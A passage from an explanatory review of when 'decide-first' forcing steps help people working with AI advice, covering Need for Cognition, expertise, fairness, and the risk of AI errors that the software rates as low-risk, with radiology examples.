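| Gajos and Mamykina | Explanation without a recommendation | High scorers (learning) |
| *Graphionale* | Diagram of the AI's argument | High scorers, on hard verbal questions |
| Cau and Spano | Explanations of loan advice | No significant difference |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, hard mazes | Highlighted path | No clear difference |
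| Vasconcelos and colleagues, medium mazes | Highlighted path | Low scorers, in an unplanned analysis |
| Exercise experiments | Help chosen for learning instead of accuracy | Low scorers (learning), in one of two experiments |

The cost-benefit account could explain some of the conflict. A highlighted path makes checking easier, so it may be most helpful to people who otherwise wouldn't bother to check. An explanation without a recommendation leaves people more to do, so it may suit those who enjoy the work. But the exercise experiments don't fit this account. The learning policy gave explanations alone to low scorers more often than to high scorers, and low scorers learned more from the policy, though only in one experiment.

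The same experiments suggest that Need for Cognition matters more for learning than for accuracy. The kinds of help that most improved learning differed significantly between high and low scorers (p = 0.002), but those that most improved accuracy did not (p = 0.10). Accuracy depended so much on whether the AI was right that a person's Need for Cognition made little difference. If so, a hospital that wants fewer errors now would do better to improve its estimate of when the AI is wrong than to test its radiologists' Need for Cognition.

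None of the results in the table concerns open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, which is different from enjoying thought. A radiologist who enjoys difficult images might still put her effort into defending her first answer, a particular risk in a decide-first design. To learn whom such a design helps, researchers would have to measure both traits.

Expertise has a clearer effect, but whether to force experts or beginners depends on the goal. Experienced radiologists resisted false marks on brain scans better than beginners, and tutors resisted an AI's bare wrong answers better than the public. Experts are therefore more likely to catch an error if software makes them look for it. They may also need the step less, and the veterinary radiologists who decided first almost never changed their minds afterwards. The formula supports forcing people who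 know enough to beat the AI if the goal is accuracy, while de Jong's argument supports forcing beginners if the goal is learning.

Selecting people by ability or temperament can also be unfair. Collins and colleagues warn that if expertise is unevenly distributed between social groups, some groups will have to work harder than others to get the same help.

### Errors that look safe

Selective forcing fails when the AI is wrong but the software rates its answer as low-risk. In the invented example, 16 of the AI's 50 errors were among the 800 low-risk images, where the radiologist would never see the forcing step. Suppose the software is worse at judging risk, so that 40 of the errors are among those images and only 10 are among the 200 where the step appears. The step would then lead the radiologist to catch 3 more errors but reject about 6 more pieces of good advice, adding about 3 errors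 overall instead of preventing 5.

The systems described above had unusually good information about risk. Ma and colleagues used a simple statistical model and picked profiles on which its confidence matched its accuracy. The exercise experiments used the answer key, and Collins and colleagues knew how the model scored on each subject. Chatbots rarely provide anything as reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models present made-up facts in the same fluent and often confident language as real ones, and cannot reliably express uncertainty. Methods for calculating a model's uncertainty from outside show promise, but this is harder for language models than it was for earlier kinds of AI.

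Estimating the person's ability as well as the AI's can help people avoid some of the AI's confident errors. When the AI was confident and wrong, people did significantly better with Ma and colleagues' selective decide-first version than when they saw only the AI's confidence. But the AI was confidently wrong on just two of the 20 profiles, so this result may not hold for other profiles. Among the AI's errors, people did significantly worse on those where the software had judged the AI more likely to be right than the person, though some of these profiles were probably harder for people anyway.

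Selective forcing may make such errors more dangerous, because people can learn to read the step's absence as a sign that a case is low-risk. One participant in Ma and colleagues' study paid closer attention when asked to answer first, but when the AI's recommendation came first, "more or less yielded to the AI's judgment." A radiologist who sees the step only on risky images may come to treat every other image as already checked.

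A hospital could weaken this habit by also showing the step on a few randomly chosen low-risk images. In the example, adding it to 40 of the 800 would cause about one extra error per 1,000 images. But the hospital could then compare the radiologist's independent answers with the AI's on images the software had rated as safe, and follow up the disagreements to find out how many errors it was missing.
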